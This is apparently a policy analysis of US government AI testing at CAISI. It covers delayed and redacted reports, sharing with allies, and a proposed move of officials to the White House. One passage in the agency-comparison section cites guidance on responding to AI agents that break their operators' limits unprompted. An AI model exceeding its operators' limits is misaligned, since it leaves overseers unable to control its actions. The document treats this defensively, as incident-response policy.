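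Federal agencies don't always need test results to be published. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys products and services for the government, to help evaluate AI before agencies use it. But private organisations and local governments run most American hospitals, power grids and water systems, and few of their staff have security clearances.

Allies can receive test results privately, but they need a common way of measuring before they can compare results. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes a network of ten members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, that CAISI founded in 2024. The network has published a list of agreed testing practices and unresolved questions. Members who follow the same practices could still get different results, which they would discover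 only by sharing them.

Openness also helps with recruitment. A researcher who gives up a much larger salary to work for the government may want papers to show the next employer. Candidates for UK AISI can also try some of its work before they apply. For example, it has released an open-source tool that saves computing time by ending a test once the estimates are precise enough. Candidates for CAISI can read its guidance and its reports on Chinese models, but they can see little of its testing of the best American models.

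### Delayed and redacted reports

Testers can delay a report until it is less useful to attackers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined results from two years of testing to show how quickly the technology was changing. Such a report can inform the public without disclosing each new model's capabilities as soon as it is released.

A delay in publishing cyber test results should probably last about four to seven months, which is how far UK AISI estimates open-weight models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks. After that, attackers can probably download a model with similar abilities, so keeping the old score secret protects very little. A much longer delay would make the report nearly useless, because models' cyber capabilities are growing quickly.

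But defenders need the warning at the start of those months, while they have time to fix their software. The government could tell them first, using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels security teams use to show who may read a document. The labels run from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. CAISI could send hospitals and utilities an amber report, which they could share only with colleagues and clients who needed it, then publish a clear version a few months later. Some amber reports would leak, but the government already accepts that risk with other cyber warnings.

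Redaction works well when people can act on a warning without knowing the details. Operators of government networks could follow the NSA's December advice on encryption without learning what the new weaknesses were. However, outsiders could not check whether the danger justified the expense of following it.

Testers can also leave out companies' names. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment gives the leading American models' results mostly as averages. These show how far Moonshot's model trails them, but they don't help a bank choose between two American models.

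Under any of these methods, the official who decides what to withhold could hide embarrassing results along with dangerous ones. A fixed publication date would make this harder, especially if officials had to give Congress a written reason for missing it.

### The move towards the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story, which did not name the officials. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leadership needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

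A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to manage CAISI jointly with him. That would have been around April, when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview and the White House removed CAISI's new director. The two accounts are compatible, but each favours the speaker's side, with one presenting the move as a remedy for the department's failings and the other as something the department had offered.

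The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in the story ABC News carried, that a White House office had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Its sources were two former officials who knew of the discussions. The request may have been a first step in the October plan or a looser substitute for it. Critics feared the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry, while others hoped the centre would gain prominence and perhaps money. The story gave no example of an altered finding.

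The White House official's explanation is plausible. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the June dispute over Anthropic's models. Testers who work near the president's advisers have a better chance of correcting a technical mistake before it becomes policy.

But the testers may now answer to too many officials. CAISI is still part of the Commerce Department, and NIST's director runs it. Kratsios and Cairncross would supervise three of its senior staff, and in October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy. If two of these officials disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release, a tester may not know whose instructions to follow.

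### A science agency, a security agency or the White House

The government could keep testing in a civilian science agency, give it to a security agency, or run it from the White House. Each choice has different strengths:

| | CAISI within NIST | A security agency such as the NSA | White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances | Borrows cleared staff and facilities | Has its own | Has cleared advisers but no laboratories |
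| Technical recruitment | Strong researchers, limited pay | Strong in hacking, mostly secret work | Few posts and frequent departures |
| Company trust | Agreements with five developers | Good on cyber, with a conflict of interest | Depends on relations with the president |
| Independence | Moderate | Moderate, but hard for outsiders to check | Weak |
| Change of administration | Survived one, with a new name and remit | Very likely to survive | Most senior staff leave |

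The NSA has the best claim to test models' hacking ability because it employs expert attackers and can use secret information about foreign governments' methods. But it both protects American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, which creates a conflict of interest. When the US government finds a flaw in commercial software, officials use a formal process to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for their own operations. A developer might worry that the NSA would treat a weakness in its model the same way.

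The NSA is also the wrong agency to test AI models for biological and chemical weapons risks. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy, which has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories would be better suited than the NSA to secretly testing models for nuclear weapons risks. But the secrecy those tests need would make it harder for a security agency to recruit researchers who want to publish, or to persuade the public that a favourable result is genuine.

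CAISI can get much of the security agencies' help without joining them. The NSA and other agencies already take part in its taskforce, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. The October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), is a good public example of this cooperation. It sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break their operators' limits without being told to. The practices include preparing to shut an agent down, preserving evidence, notifying the government and informing the public.

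A testing body in the White House would have the most influence but also the least protection from politics. Axios reported in June that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing David Sacks's work, including the campaign for federal law to override state AI laws. Transformer reported that Baasch also pushed for terms friendlier to industry during the dispute over Anthropic's models. Testers working in the White House might find it harder to report findings that would upset a negotiation with a developer. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests already undermines trust in its oversight of AI.

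A move could also make records harder to obtain. The Freedom of Information Act covers Cairncross's office, and Protect Democracy used it to get an index of the framework records. The Act does not cover the president's immediate staff, so if testers joined that staff, an outside group might not get even an index.

Britain gives its testers influence without putting them in the prime minister's office. UK AISI is part of the science ministry, but its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer cautions that this arrangement may not work in the United States because the two governments operate differently. Still, the United States could adopt the most useful part by giving CAISI's director a regular place in White House meetings about frontier models.

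On this evidence, a civilian agency is best placed to run most tests, if it can borrow specialists with security clearances and reach decision-makers quickly. Such an agency can deal with every kind of risk, publish some of its work and keep its staff when a president leaves. CAISI isn't fully independent within the Commerce Department, but moving it to the White House would bring its testers closer to political pressure.

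### Whether the government has lost capacity or moved it

The October plan concerned three of perhaps 33 people at CAISI. If they keep directing its tests from the White House, authority will move but the government will lose little skill. CAISI will lose more if they become full-time policy advisers, because it has few senior staff to replace them. The loss also depends heavily on whether they move permanently or on loan. Federal employees on loan usually return to their old agency, while advisers who move permanently may leave when the president's term ends in January 2029.

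The halt on reports does not reduce the testers' skills, at least at first. But it means fewer people can act on the findings, and the tests may get worse over time because fewer outsiders can catch mistakes. Deregulation does not explain either change well, because the administration ordered the halt while taking a larger part in decisions about new models. A government that favoured strict regulation might also want to keep results secret and testers under close control.

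Outsiders don't know how many reports on American models CAISI has withheld, or whether it has written any since June. Nor do they know whether officials have changed any findings, or how much the classified hacking benchmark draws on CAISI's work. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the new review process could influence how companies develop AI, though many of its details were confidential.

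Congress could ask the Government Accountability Office, which has auditors with security clearances, to count the withheld reports and compare the testers' drafts with the versions that reached the White House. The auditors could then tell the public how often officials had changed a conclusion, without revealing what any of the reports said.
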